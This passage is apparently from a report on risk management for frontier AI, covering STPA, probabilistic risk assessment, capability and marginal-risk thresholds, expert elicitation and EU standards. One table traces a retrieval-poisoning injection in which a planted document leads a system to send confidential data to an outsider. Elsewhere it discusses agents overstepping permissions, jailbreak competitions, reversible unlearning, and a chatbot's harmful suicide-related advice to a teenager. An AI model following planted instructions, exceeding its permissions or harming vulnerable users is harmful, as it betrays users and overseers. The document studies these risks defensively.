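These cases show that people can apply STPA to AI projects and other complex software in hours or weeks, and that developers can act on the findings. They show much less about what STPA misses. Rismani and colleagues compared it with FMEA on text-to-image models and concluded that STPA was more structured and took better account of how a company organises its work. But they report this only in general terms in their guideline, without counting what each method found or missed. They also didn't follow the three projects to see what later went wrong.

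Two analysts working separately could roughly estimate how many hazards they have both missed. Suppose the first finds 24 and the second finds 20, with 12 on both lists. The first analyst found 12 of the second's 20, or 60 per cent. If the first analyst also found 60 per cent of all the hazards, there are about 24 / 0.6 = 40 in total. Together the analysts found 32 (24 + 20 − 12), so about eight are missing. The true number is probably higher, because some hazards, likely including emergent ones, are hard for everyone to see.

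Google could learn more from its own records by checking, for each outage in a system its engineers had analysed, whether the cause was on their list, was missing from the list but involved parts of their diagram, or lay outside the diagram. Many causes of the second kind would suggest that the analysts needed more time or training, while many of the third kind would suggest that they had drawn the boundary too narrowly. Google could also compare outage rates with those of systems nobody had analysed, but it would have to allow for its engineers having applied STPA to some of the most complex systems, which may have more outages anyway.

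## Numerical risk models and thresholds for frontier AI

An STPA produces a list of ways a system could become unsafe but no probabilities, so the company still has to decide which risks it can accept. Nuclear and aviation regulators make part of that decision with numbers, and several research groups want AI developers to do the same.

### Criteria in nuclear power and aviation

According to Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, nuclear plant operators in the United States must show that the chance of damage to a reactor's core is below 1 in 10,000 a year, and the chance of a large radioactive release below 1 in a million. A hundred reactors exactly at these limits would average one damaged core per century and one large release every 10,000 years. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) mentions requirements that the probability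 of a catastrophic aircraft failure be below 1 in a billion per flight-hour.

Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours (about 114,000 years), so engineers calculate failure rates as low as one in a billion hours from parts they can test. Suppose either of two systems can keep an aircraft flying, and each fails about once in 32,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both systems fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. The calculation is wrong if one cause can disable both, as with the two payment checks that relied on the same database.

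Nuclear engineers estimate the risk of accidents numerically for a whole plant. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes how they start from an event such as a broken coolant pipe, trace what happens if each safety system works or fails, and use fault trees to estimate how likely each system is to fail. The probabilities come from operating records, component tests and expert judgement. This approach, called probabilistic risk assessment, gained influence after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where equipment failures and human errors interacted in ways that were hard to predict with older analyses. Engineers can therefore use numerical methods to account for some interactions, provided they know the parts and have records of how they behave.

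Some regulators rely less on numbers. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation judges each plant individually and mainly asks operators to reduce risk until any further reduction would cost far more than it was worth, a principle known as ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). But in all four industries that Behrens and Özcan compared (nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation), government agencies commonly define what is acceptable and companies must prove that they comply, whereas AI developers mostly set their own limits.

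### Capability thresholds

Thresholds for frontier AI usually concern what a model can do. A developer might test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and add safeguards if that ability exceeds a preset level. Ziosi and colleagues point out that such capability thresholds are a proxy for risk and don't express it as likelihood and severity.

Developers' risk thresholds can be worded very loosely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 scoring exercise, scored one developer's framework 0 per cent on whether it states its risk tolerance fully in numbers. The framework defines its highest threshold as capabilities that present "a meaningful risk of a qualitatively new threat vector". It indicates severity in places, for example by mentioning millions of deaths, but it gives no probabilities, so a reader can't tell whether "meaningful" is closer to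 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000.

A big practical advantage of capability thresholds is that a company can test a model's abilities before release, whereas it can't yet measure how often people will misuse the model. The drawback is that the same score can correspond to very different risks. If the imaginary company's model finds 60 per cent of the security flaws in a test, it poses a much larger risk when anyone can use it than when only a hundred vetted customers can. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) adds that a company that never estimates the risk can't tell how much its safeguards reduce it.

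Even a test that measures failures directly may not give a usable probability. Developers often let an AI agent take a fixed number of steps and record how often it oversteps its permissions. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) argues that this rate can't distinguish a persistent agent from a weak barrier. For example, one agent might try ten times per task against a barrier that stops 99 per cent of attempts, and another might try once against a barrier that stops 90 per cent. Both get through in about 10 per cent of tasks. If customers let both agents run ten times as long, the first might make a hundred attempts and get through in about 63 per cent of tasks, while the second might still try only once and get through in 10 per cent.

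### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers can't copy the nuclear method unchanged because it assumes engineers can identify most of the ways a system can fail in advance, which is much harder for a general-purpose model in an open-ended setting. Wisakanto and colleagues add that nobody can split a neural network into components with known failure rates, as engineers can with a power grid. Their adapted method, PRA for AI, gives up precision for breadth because they prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one.

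Assessors begin with a list of the system's aspects, in four categories:

- **Capabilities:** what the system can do, such as planning or writing code.
- **Domain knowledge:** what it knows about subjects such as biology or computer security.
- **Affordances:** the tools, access and surroundings that let it act.
- **Impact domains:** the people, institutions and ecosystems that it could harm.

Assessors take each aspect of the system in turn, imagine it at the highest level plausible for that system while everything else stays the same, and ask what new harm becomes possible. They consider harm from competence, such as a model planning a fraud well, and harm from incompetence, such as a model misreading a dose. In more thorough versions of the method, they also examine pairs of aspects, because two that seem harmless separately may be dangerous together.

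Next, they trace a risk pathway from the system to the harm, working either forwards from an aspect or backwards from a harm. Wisakanto and colleagues illustrate the six parts of a pathway with an AI system that looks up answers in a collection of documents.

| Part of the pathway | Example |
|---|---|
| Source aspect | The system can add outside documents to its collection |
| First hazard | An attacker supplies a document containing hidden instructions |
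| Intermediate step | The system stores the document |
| Propagation | The system retrieves the document while answering an ordinary question |
| Final hazard | It sends confidential data to an outsider |
| Harmed domain | People's privacy and security |

Assessors then rate how severe the outcome would be, using a six-level scale that covers deaths as well as economic, environmental and other damage.

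| Severity level | Deaths (at least) | Comparable event |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | A bad multi-car crash |
| 2. Tragic | 20 | A plane crash |
| 3. Severe | 700 | The attacks of 11 September 2001 |
| 4. Devastating | 40,000 | The Iraq War |
| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million | The Second World War |
| 6. Globally catastrophic | 500 million | A third world war |

Likelihood levels run from 8, for odds between 1 in 10 and certainty, down to 0, for things that are practically impossible. Most levels span a factor of ten, although the scale has a gap between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion. Assessors estimate the likelihood in stages, for instance:

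P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Suppose the imaginary company fears that criminals will use its model to shut down a hospital's computers, causing at least 20 deaths. It estimates the three probabilities for the coming year at 0.5, 0.04 and 0.1. Their product is 0.002, or 1 in 500, which falls in likelihood level 6. The number of deaths puts the outcome in severity level 2. A spreadsheet looks up the two levels in a risk matrix and returns a risk level from 0 to 9.

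Assessors who work as a team make their estimates separately, discuss large differences, and keep the highest estimate that remains after the discussion. The spreadsheet then produces a report card with the highest risk level for each group of aspects and for the system as a whole. It also produces a grid with the number of scenarios at each combination of severity and likelihood, and a log of the reasoning and assumptions behind every estimate.

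Reporting the highest level stops minor risks from diluting a serious one, but it hides the combined effect of many risks. If the company lists a hundred independent scenarios, each with a 1 in 500 chance, the chance that at least one happens is about 18 per cent, which would be two likelihood levels higher. The report card would look the same as for a single scenario, though a careful reader could spot the problem in the grid.

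PRA for AI is better than most methods at prompting people to think about society. Its list of ways harm can spread includes "accrual", in which small harms add up to a large one, and "correlation", in which many organisations adopt similar models and make the same mistakes. An assessor who used these prompts might think of the forty companies that each make online information slightly less reliable. But the assessment covers one company's system at a time, and Wisakanto and colleagues name failures across several AI systems as a priority for future research.

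Wisakanto and colleagues also acknowledge that different assessors may not reproduce the same estimates, and that the method can't fully address risks nobody has imagined. Expert reviewers liked how it breaks scenarios into steps. However, the 2025 spreadsheet was an early version in its first user tests, and the researchers left studies of its coverage and consistency for later.

### A worked estimate with a missing pathway

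Touzet and colleagues define risk modelling as building scenarios that trace each step from a hazard to a harm, then estimating how likely and how severe each scenario is. They argue that companies and researchers usually do these two things separately. Without a scenario, a capability score is only an input to a risk estimate. Scenarios also need estimates before they can help anyone choose between two safeguards.

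In a hypothetical example, a company expects criminals to make 20 serious attempts a year to get its model to attack a hospital. Each attempt has a 0.1 chance of getting past the request filter, and each one that does has a 0.05 chance of getting past the staff who review suspicious activity. The company therefore expects one attempt to get past both every ten years, on average.

Expected attacks per year = 20 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.1

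The company should therefore expect one successful attack every ten years. If all three figures are too high by a factor of three, the true rate is about 0.004 attacks a year, or one every 270 years. If they are all too low by the same factor, the true rate is 2.7 attacks a year, which is 729 times as high.

Errors in the three figures can partly cancel out. If each figure were equally likely to be three times too high or too low, independently of the others, the answer would be within a factor of three of the truth in six of eight cases. But the same people usually supply all three figures, and an analyst who underestimates criminals will probably expect too few attempts and trust both barriers too much.

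The figure for the second barrier also has to describe attackers who have already passed the first, who are likely to be the most skilled. If 40 per cent of them get past the reviewers, the estimate is 0.8 attacks a year. Attackers also learn from failure. Touzet and colleagues give the example of phishing, where a hundred failed attempts help criminals design the next one, so a model that treats every attempt alike will underestimate the risk. Analysts can include some of these dependencies in a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows how the probability of each event depends on others. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using such networks to set thresholds based on several factors rather than on capability alone.

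Some emergent hazards would make a figure in this calculation out of date. If the reviewers see only false alarms for three months and start dismissing alarms without checking them, the 0.05 might rise to 0.5, and the expected number of attacks to 1 a year. The company could detect this by sending the reviewers test cases every month.

The calculation also leaves out any pathway that nobody listed. Suppose a reseller offers its own copy of the model without the filter or the reviewers. Criminals make ten attempts a year through the reseller, and half succeed. The true total is now 5.1 attacks a year, but the company's calculation still gives 0.1, and even the pessimistic version gives only 2.7. The company could spend a year measuring its three figures perfectly and still get 0.1, because none of them covers the reseller.

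Only evidence from outside the calculation can reveal the gap. An analyst drawing a control diagram might notice that the company has no control over the reseller's copy. Otherwise, the company will learn that something is missing from the attacks themselves, since five in a year would be almost impossible if the expected number were 0.1. This is an advantage of numerical estimates, because a company that had only called the risk "low" could argue that five attacks were consistent with its assessment. But waiting to see whether the estimate was wrong is unacceptable for a hazard that could kill millions.

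### How far experts disagree

The nine models that Murray and colleagues built follow the same pattern in much more detail. They cover attacks ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by a powerful state. Each multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker per year, the chance of success and the damage in dollars from a successful attack. The researchers first used crime data and case studies to estimate these figures for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. They then estimated how the figures would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve particular problems from two computer security benchmarks.

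For the second step, the researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine considered only one scenario, in which a criminal group attacks small companies with ransomware. For each factor and benchmark problem, they gave a best guess, the highest and lowest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. They discussed their reasons in an online workshop and then estimated again. A full set would have required 50 such answers per expert in each round, so the researchers left out steps that attackers already completed at least 85 per cent of the time.

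The researchers combined the experts' answers using Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a value for each factor from one expert's range, calculates the total damage, and repeats this many times with different experts. The resulting spread of possible losses reflects both each expert's uncertainty and the differences between experts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) covers Monte Carlo simulation in more general terms.

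The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, perhaps partly because quantities, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark problems got harder.

The researchers also checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as people should if they take their colleagues' views seriously. The correlation averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts did this and others hardly did. One expert's estimate for attackers with AI was a third of the figure for attackers without it, and that expert may have overlooked the starting value.

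Nine experts can't estimate thousands of values, so Murray and colleagues also asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five different cybersecurity experts. Its probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, but its quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. Because such differences multiply, being 70 per cent lower on three factors would make the total 37 times lower. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimate of the added risk was in some cases more than ten times the language model's. The estimates for the other eight scenarios came from the language model, with one human expert checking for implausible values, so they may be too low.

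According to the models, the AI systems of October 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. In choosing scenarios, they favoured types of attack that were already common. This is sensible for a first attempt, since common attacks have the most data, but it tends to exclude the unfamiliar hazards that a general-purpose model might create.

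Cybersecurity risk is also one of the easier kinds to estimate. Experts have decades of breach reports and records of software flaws, whereas estimates for biological weapons depend on reasoning about attacks that haven't happened, as *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out. For broader risks, researchers consult larger groups. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, participants estimated how severe the harm from each of 24 kinds of risk might be over five years. These include misinformation and economic harms, which a model of cyberattacks leaves out. Of the experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

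A larger panel doesn't guarantee a reliable answer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that experts' median forecast for the arrival of advanced AI shifted by more than 69 years when researchers described it differently. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of experts gave AI an 81 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30 per cent. Experts also have no track record of predicting AGI, so it is hard to tell whose estimates are well calibrated.

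Estimates also depend on who is asked. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power was 5 per cent, and the mean was 16.2 per cent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares this with the audience at a Harvard talk, whose mean estimate before it began was 50.5 per cent. The gap isn't surprising, because the audience had chosen to attend and answered a slightly different question. But even the researchers' median and mean would fall into different likelihood levels in PRA for AI, so an assessor would have to choose between them.

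### What the numbers can support

Touzet and colleagues argue that numbers make it easier to compare scenarios, to find the step where AI adds most to the danger, and to state how uncertain an estimate is. Murray and colleagues add that numbers let experts pinpoint where they disagree. If one expert thinks an estimate of 0.1 attacks a year is too low, for example, the experts can work out whether they disagree about the criminals, the filter or the reviewers, whereas an argument about whether a risk is "moderate" may never reveal why they disagree. Supporters of quantification don't claim that it makes estimates accurate, and Touzet and colleagues warn against "quantitative bias", the habit of giving numbers too much weight because they look precise.

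Some conclusions also hold when the risk estimate is far off. In the worked estimate, halving the share of attempts that pass the filter halves the number of attacks along that pathway, whether the true number is 0.004 or 2.7. If improving the filter costs $50,000 and an equal improvement in the reviewers' performance costs $400,000, the company should start with the filter. It doesn't need to know the true risk to make this choice, but it does need to have identified the right pathway. If the estimate includes the reseller's copy, the two improvements would have no effect on 5 of the 5.1 attacks.

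Comparing the total with a fixed limit is much harder to justify. If a regulator allowed one successful attack every five years, or 0.2 a year, the company's estimate of 0.1 would pass. But the range runs from 0.004 to 2.7, far below the limit to far above it, so the estimate would be very little evidence that the risk was acceptable. The company would also have a strong incentive to choose favourable figures, and outsiders would have few records they could use to challenge them.

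Touzet and colleagues report that the US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, doesn't accept probabilistic estimates as evidence for certifying a submarine, because nobody can verify them. Engineers have to show through measurements and tests that the hull will stay watertight. Touzet and colleagues want a similar standard for the worst AI risks, with proof that certain outcomes can't happen, but they acknowledge that current AI models are too opaque for such proof.

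Jackson and colleagues concluded after a workshop with 22 experts that existing risk models can't accommodate the number of variables and changing interactions that AI involves. The European Union's code of practice tells developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling, but experts don't agree on what that is. How to validate a model of an event that has never happened remains an open question.

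For now, the British approach to nuclear safety may suit AI better than the American one. A company that has to reduce risk as far as is reasonable can use rough numbers to compare safeguards, without proving that its model will cause fewer than one disaster in a million years. It would still need someone independent to judge what is reasonable, as the Office for Nuclear Regulation does for each plant, and someone to look for resellers before anyone calculates the risk.

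## Comparing the standards with frontier AI

The trouble with numerical limits is one of 39 open problems that Ziosi and colleagues found when they compared established risk management with current practice in frontier AI. They reviewed the literature on most steps of ISO's cycle. For each step, they described what the standards call for, what AI developers do and what is harder with frontier models, then listed the unsettled questions and who is best placed to work on them. Some of the same researchers had earlier compared developers' safety frameworks with standards in *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025).

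They sort all but one of the problems into three classes, because a gap in the science needs a different remedy from a rule that companies ignore.

| Class | Problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict with established risk management | 18 | Drawing a boundary around a model that many companies adapt |
| Poor implementation | 12 | Getting developers to consider foreseeable misuse |
| No scientific consensus | 8 | Making a model permanently lose dangerous knowledge |

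In some conflicts in the largest class, an established technique doesn't suit AI, for example because it can't represent complex interactions. In others, the standards are sound but developers depart from them, for example by using capability thresholds in place of risk criteria. Not all 18 conflicts are therefore faults in the standards.

The totals are also a poor guide to how serious the problems in each area are. Risk identification has only five problems, compared with eleven for risk analysis, but Ziosi and colleagues warn that a short list may mean researchers don't yet understand an area well enough to identify its problems. They also don't treat monitoring and review as a separate activity, although ISO relies on it to deal with change. They do discuss monitoring after release as part of risk analysis.

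### Where interactions escape the process

Several of the problems bear directly on hazards that arise from how the parts of a system interact. A safety assessor normally begins with the intended use, which the maker of an infusion pump can state in a sentence. A general-purpose model has no fixed purpose, and its customers keep finding new uses for it. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations don't systematically list ways people could misuse their systems. Developers' safety frameworks focus more on what a model can do and tends to do than on the tools, access and surroundings that customers give it.

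Supply chains also make the boundary hard to draw. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation determines its role, such as producer, provider or customer, but one company can have several roles, and a customer that retrains a model becomes a kind of producer. Suppose a software firm adapts the imaginary company's model to read invoices and sells the result to bookkeepers, who connect it to their bank. The model attaches a warning to any invoice it can't read reliably, but the software firm removes the warnings because its screen has no room for them. The bookkeepers see a list without warnings and pay it. Even if all three assessed their own part competently, the hazard could remain at the handover from the imaginary company to the software firm. Ziosi and colleagues find no standard way to list such dependencies or to say who is responsible for each connection. Some people have proposed an "AI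 bill of materials", similar to a list of ingredients, which would show the bookkeepers whose model they were using but not that somebody had removed its warnings.

Interactions can also be non-linear, meaning a small disturbance has a disproportionate effect. In an example from Flehmig and colleagues, a minor sensor fault slightly distorts an AI system's output while its operator has slight doubts about the system, and the operator ignores a critical warning. Neither the fault nor the doubt would rank high in a register that lists them separately. Ziosi and colleagues share the IEC's doubts about using conventional techniques on problems like this.

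The AI standards recommend looking for possible events in incidents involving similar systems. This works poorly for events without precedent. Public incident databases also depend largely on voluntary reports, so they over-represent incidents that attracted attention, which aren't necessarily the most likely or the most severe.

Safeguards for AI are also hard to assess under ISO/IEC 23894, which says an organisation has to consider how well its controls work and whether they might fail. An engineer choosing a pressure valve can consult decades of records, but many AI safeguards are too new to have any. In one public competition, participants produced more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies. Methods meant to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge suppress it in most situations, but an attacker can often recover it.

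Guide 51 ranks safeguards by reliability, with inherently safe design first, then guards, then instructions to users. For a model, the closest equivalent to safe design is filtering its training data. Ziosi and colleagues cite evidence that filtering can reliably keep complex scientific knowledge out of a model but works less well on simpler tendencies such as toxic language, so developers can't assume that the top-ranked safeguard is the most effective.

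Tests of safeguards also tend to be short, while some harm builds up over months. Ziosi and colleagues mention a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. ChatGPT had given him harmful advice and mentioned suicide 1,275 times across many separate chats. A test that examines one conversation at a time can miss a pattern like that.

### Marginal risk

Nobody can state the total risk of a frontier model with much confidence, so many developers ask how much risk a release adds. This marginal risk is the difference between the risk with the new model and the risk in some baseline. GovAI's policy brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* calls this approach generally sensible, because people can often compare two situations without knowing the absolute probability of disaster in either.

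An assessment of marginal risk depends on the baseline. A developer can compare its model with a world without modern AI, the models of an earlier year, its own previous model or a competitor's model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a review of developers' safety policies, found that the policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use.

Suppose criminals in a country carry out 10 serious attacks a year on hospitals without help from AI. Three developers release models one after another, and each considers a release acceptable if it adds no more than 3 attacks a year to the number at the time.

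| Release | Attacks a year before | Attacks a year after | Added to the current number | Added to the number without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 12 | 14 | 2 | 4 |
| Third | 14 | 16 | 2 | 6 |

Every release passes, yet attacks rise by 60 per cent, which Ziosi and colleagues call a "boiling frog" dynamic. The second and third releases would both have failed if they had been measured against the world without AI. A percentage limit would make the problem worse, because the permitted increase would grow with the risk. If each release could add 20 per cent to the current number, the third could take the total to about 17. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends expressing increases in absolute terms for the related reason that a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

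The third developer can reasonably reply that the first two models are already available, so cancelling the third would leave 14 attacks a year, not 10. That is true, and it matters when judging the effect of a single decision. But it doesn't show that 16 attacks a year are acceptable, and nobody in the example has to decide whether they are.

Comparing a model with a competitor's can also weaken safeguards. According to GovAI, some safety frameworks let a company reduce its protections if a rival has released a similar model with weaker ones. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns about extending this comparison to models that rivals are only expected to release. Two developers could each expect the other to launch anyway, conclude that their own launch adds almost no risk, and go ahead.

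*marginal risk is bs*, a blog post, rejects the concept of marginal risk as an excuse to keep building dangerous systems. A commenter objected that there are only three to ten frontier developers, so one developer's marginal risk should be no more than three to ten times smaller than the total. The author replied with an example in which three developers each have an independent 80 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 99.2 per cent with all three developers and 96 per cent with two. The third therefore adds only 3.2 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total, despite being as dangerous as the others. The probabilities are extreme, but the arithmetic is correct, and it shows that a developer's marginal risk can look smallest when the total risk is highest.

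A moving baseline lets risk climb only when each release is allowed to add a little. European transport regulators use a moving baseline without that allowance. Under their principle, known by its French initials, GAMAB, a new system may bring no more risk than the best existing ones. All three releases in the table would fail that test.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes that loss-of-control scenarios can't be compared with a baseline world without AI, since there would be no AI to lose control of. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) still considers marginal risk useful for comparing a model with ordinary tools such as internet search, but objects to using every available model as a baseline because some widely copied models already lack adequate safeguards.

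### Hazards that no organisation owns

Ziosi and colleagues class the build-up of risk across companies as a problem of implementation, but the standards themselves seem to be at fault. All three developers in the table could follow ISO 31000 carefully and risk could still build up across them, because ISO asks each organisation to consider its external context but makes nobody responsible for the combined risk.

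Competitive pressure can lead companies to cut testing even while they follow the ISO cycle. Under ISO's definition, a rival's earlier launch is a risk to the imaginary company, and one way to treat it is to cut testing from eight weeks to seven. The rival then records the company's faster schedule as a new risk and cuts its own testing to six weeks. ISO does ask organisations to check whether a treatment creates new risks, so the company may notice that its own tests have become weaker, but it has much less reason to record that its decision weakened its rival's tests too.

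When many organisations rely on the same model, each can assess its own risk correctly and still miss the risk that they all fail at once. Suppose 50 pharmacy chains use AI to check doses, and each chain's checker gives bad advice on one day in 1,000. If the chains use unrelated models, ten of them will practically never fail on the same day, and patients or doctors can get a second opinion from another chain. If all 50 use the same model and its faults affect them all together, every chain fails at once about every two years and nine months, even though each chain's own failure rate is still one day in 1,000.

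Bank regulators are familiar with this problem, because a bank can look sound while holding the same investments as every other bank. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) applies their approach to AI agents, starting with the risk from a single agent and then covering shared exposure and contagion. The book also discusses a limit of the comparison, which is that AI agents have no equivalent of the capital that banks hold to absorb losses.

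Dependence grows more slowly. Suppose a chain has 100 pharmacists who can check doses by hand, and lets the number fall by a tenth each year because the model does well. Here too the baseline moves, so the drop from one year to the next always looks modest, but only 59 remain after five years and 35 after ten. If other chains do the same, spare capacity elsewhere shrinks too, so switching off a faulty model becomes more dangerous every year even if the model itself never changes. A chain could guard against its own decline by setting a fixed minimum, but it could do little about the decline at other chains.

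### The European risk-management standard

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to manage the risks to people. It treats some systems as high-risk because they could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* explains that legislators modelled the Act on product safety rules but extended protection to fundamental rights.

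The Act leaves much of the detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU has published a reference to such a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider that follows the standard meets the duties it covers (the "presumption of conformity"). According to slides from Standards Norway, the Commission's principle was "international first", so the European bodies were to build on ISO and IEC work if it covered the same type of risks.

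Two publications from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) compare international standards with the AI Act's requirements. *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan in support of the AI Act* (Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2023) found that the standards partly covered the requirements and that European bodies already planned to fill many of the gaps. On risk management, the later brief *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024) finds that existing ISO/IEC work tends to protect the objectives of organisations using AI, whereas the Act protects individuals. It calls the differences "fundamental". ISO/IEC 23894 as it stands also can't support a presumption of conformity, because it contains only guidance. The brief does find clauses worth reusing in ISO/IEC 42001, although that standard's aims also differ from the Act's.

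The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) reports that the European committee then declined to develop the risk-management standard jointly with ISO and IEC, citing the specific European context. The committee's own draft, prEN 18228, departs completely from the ISO and IEC approach, as the text on iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* page shows.

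| | ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 | Draft prEN 18228 |
|---|---|---|
| What is at stake | The organisation's objectives | People's health, safety and fundamental rights |
| Meaning of risk | Effect of uncertainty on objectives | Probability of harm combined with its severity |
| Force | Guidance | Requirements, with some guidance |
| Acceptable level | The organisation decides | The provider decides, using objective criteria |

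The draft is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". Under it, the contract and insurance in the imaginary company's pharmacy deal would no longer count as reducing the risk. But the draft sets no acceptable level of risk, so much would depend on the criteria the company chose and who checked them.

The draft also broadens Guide 51's definition of harm by adding interference with fundamental rights, which can occur without injury or loss. For example, reading someone's private data without consent interferes with their rights even if they never find out. Damage to property or the environment counts as harm only if it can harm people's health or rights.

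The definition of foreseeable misuse is the most promising detail for emergent hazards, because it includes misuse that results from interaction with other systems, "including other AI systems". The provider of a purchasing agent would have to consider what happens when its agent negotiates with a supplier's agent. But the process deals with the risks of one AI system at a time. If forty similar systems are in use, the process doesn't require each provider to assess their combined effects or give providers a way to learn what the other systems are doing.

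The standard also doesn't deal directly with frontier developers. The JRC notes that the Commission's request leaves out the Act's separate duties for general-purpose models, though the standards should work for high-risk systems that contain such models. The standard would therefore cover the imaginary company's model as a component of someone else's product.

Work has gone slowly. The committee finished a draft in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission with a revised scope, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The public enquiry opened in May 2026, and its German part ran from 11 September to 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* page (2026). iTeh Standards forecasts publication on 30 March 2027.

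The main high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026, well before that. In November 2025 the Commission proposed linking them to the availability of standards and other support, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports. The amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). If the forecast holds, providers will have the finished text about eight months before the December 2027 date.

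### Adding people and organisations to the equation

A product-style definition of risk leaves open how an assessor should allow for the people around the product. Flehmig and colleagues' proposal of December 2025, the factor for "socio-technical alignment", is an attempt to answer this. They build the factor from three scores:

STA = f(STA_tech, STA_human, STA_org)

The technical score reflects how clearly the AI system and its developers explain its task and limits. The human score reflects operators' competence, knowledge and trust, and the organisational score reflects training and safety culture. A weakness in any of the three worsens the overall value.

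Flehmig and colleagues use the example of a system for fuelling ships with liquid hydrogen. If hydrogen leaks, an AI system predicts whether the gas will become concentrated enough to burn within 200 seconds. A warning lets the operators act before the concentration reaches that point and triggers an automatic emergency shutdown. The paper compares a basic design with a safeguarded one, which adds one component to monitor the AI and another to check its input data.

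On a conventional event tree, which traces what follows from the leak, the extra components help because the AI misses fewer leaks, leading to fewer accidents and shutdowns. Flehmig and colleagues object that the same components make the operators' job harder. An operator may have to choose between the AI, the monitor and their own experience when these disagree, perhaps without training for that situation. Unless the organisation explains the monitor and updates its procedures, the safeguards could increase the risk.

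The objection is sound, but the equation adds less than it seems to. Flehmig and colleagues give no values, so suppose the basic design causes 10 accidents in 100,000 fuellings and the event tree predicts 6 for the safeguarded one. If the alignment factor rises from 1 to 1.5, the adjusted figure is 9 and the safeguards are still worth having, but at 1.8 it is 10.8 and they are harmful. The decision therefore depends on the alignment factor, which nobody yet knows how to measure, and the function f is unspecified.

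An analyst could also count the same effect twice. Flehmig and colleagues say that alignment affects the probabilities in the event tree, such as the probability that operators respond to a warning. An analyst who has already lowered that probability because the operators are confused shouldn't then multiply the result by a factor for confusion. Flehmig and colleagues acknowledge that the traditional equation can include such effects indirectly, but say analysts may neglect them there. They also say that their example doesn't formally validate the factor. The factor would probably be more useful as a set of questions to ask before estimating each probability than as a multiplier afterwards.

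### The case for generic standards

Defenders of ISO 31000 can answer that much of this criticism expects specialist guidance from a general guideline. ISO designed it for organizations as different as charities and chemical plants, so it can't cover details such as how to test a language model. Other fields have more specific documents for their own risks. Makers of medical devices, for example, use ISO 14971, and the European draft borrows from it. The draft also includes an annex on ISO 31000, which suggests that the committee saw some value in explaining how the two relate.

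Organisations can also extend a general framework through profiles, which adapt it to a technology or sector without replacing it. NIST published one for generative AI in 2024. According to Ziosi and colleagues, it highlights human behaviour and interactions between people and AI as sources of risk, and calls for monitoring after release. A profile can therefore add some of the prompts missing from the general text, and NIST can revise it without reopening the whole framework. But somebody has to know what to add, which is hardest for hazards without precedent.

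A less obvious benefit of the standards is a shared vocabulary. In computer security, "threat modelling" means working out how attackers could harm a system, but people who work on frontier AI sometimes use it to mean working out how an AI system could harm society. If a security team and a safety team both reported that they had finished the threat model, a manager might not notice that they had answered different questions. Ziosi and colleagues take their definitions from ISO's risk-management vocabulary, and they could hardly have sorted 39 problems from a scattered literature without some common set of steps.

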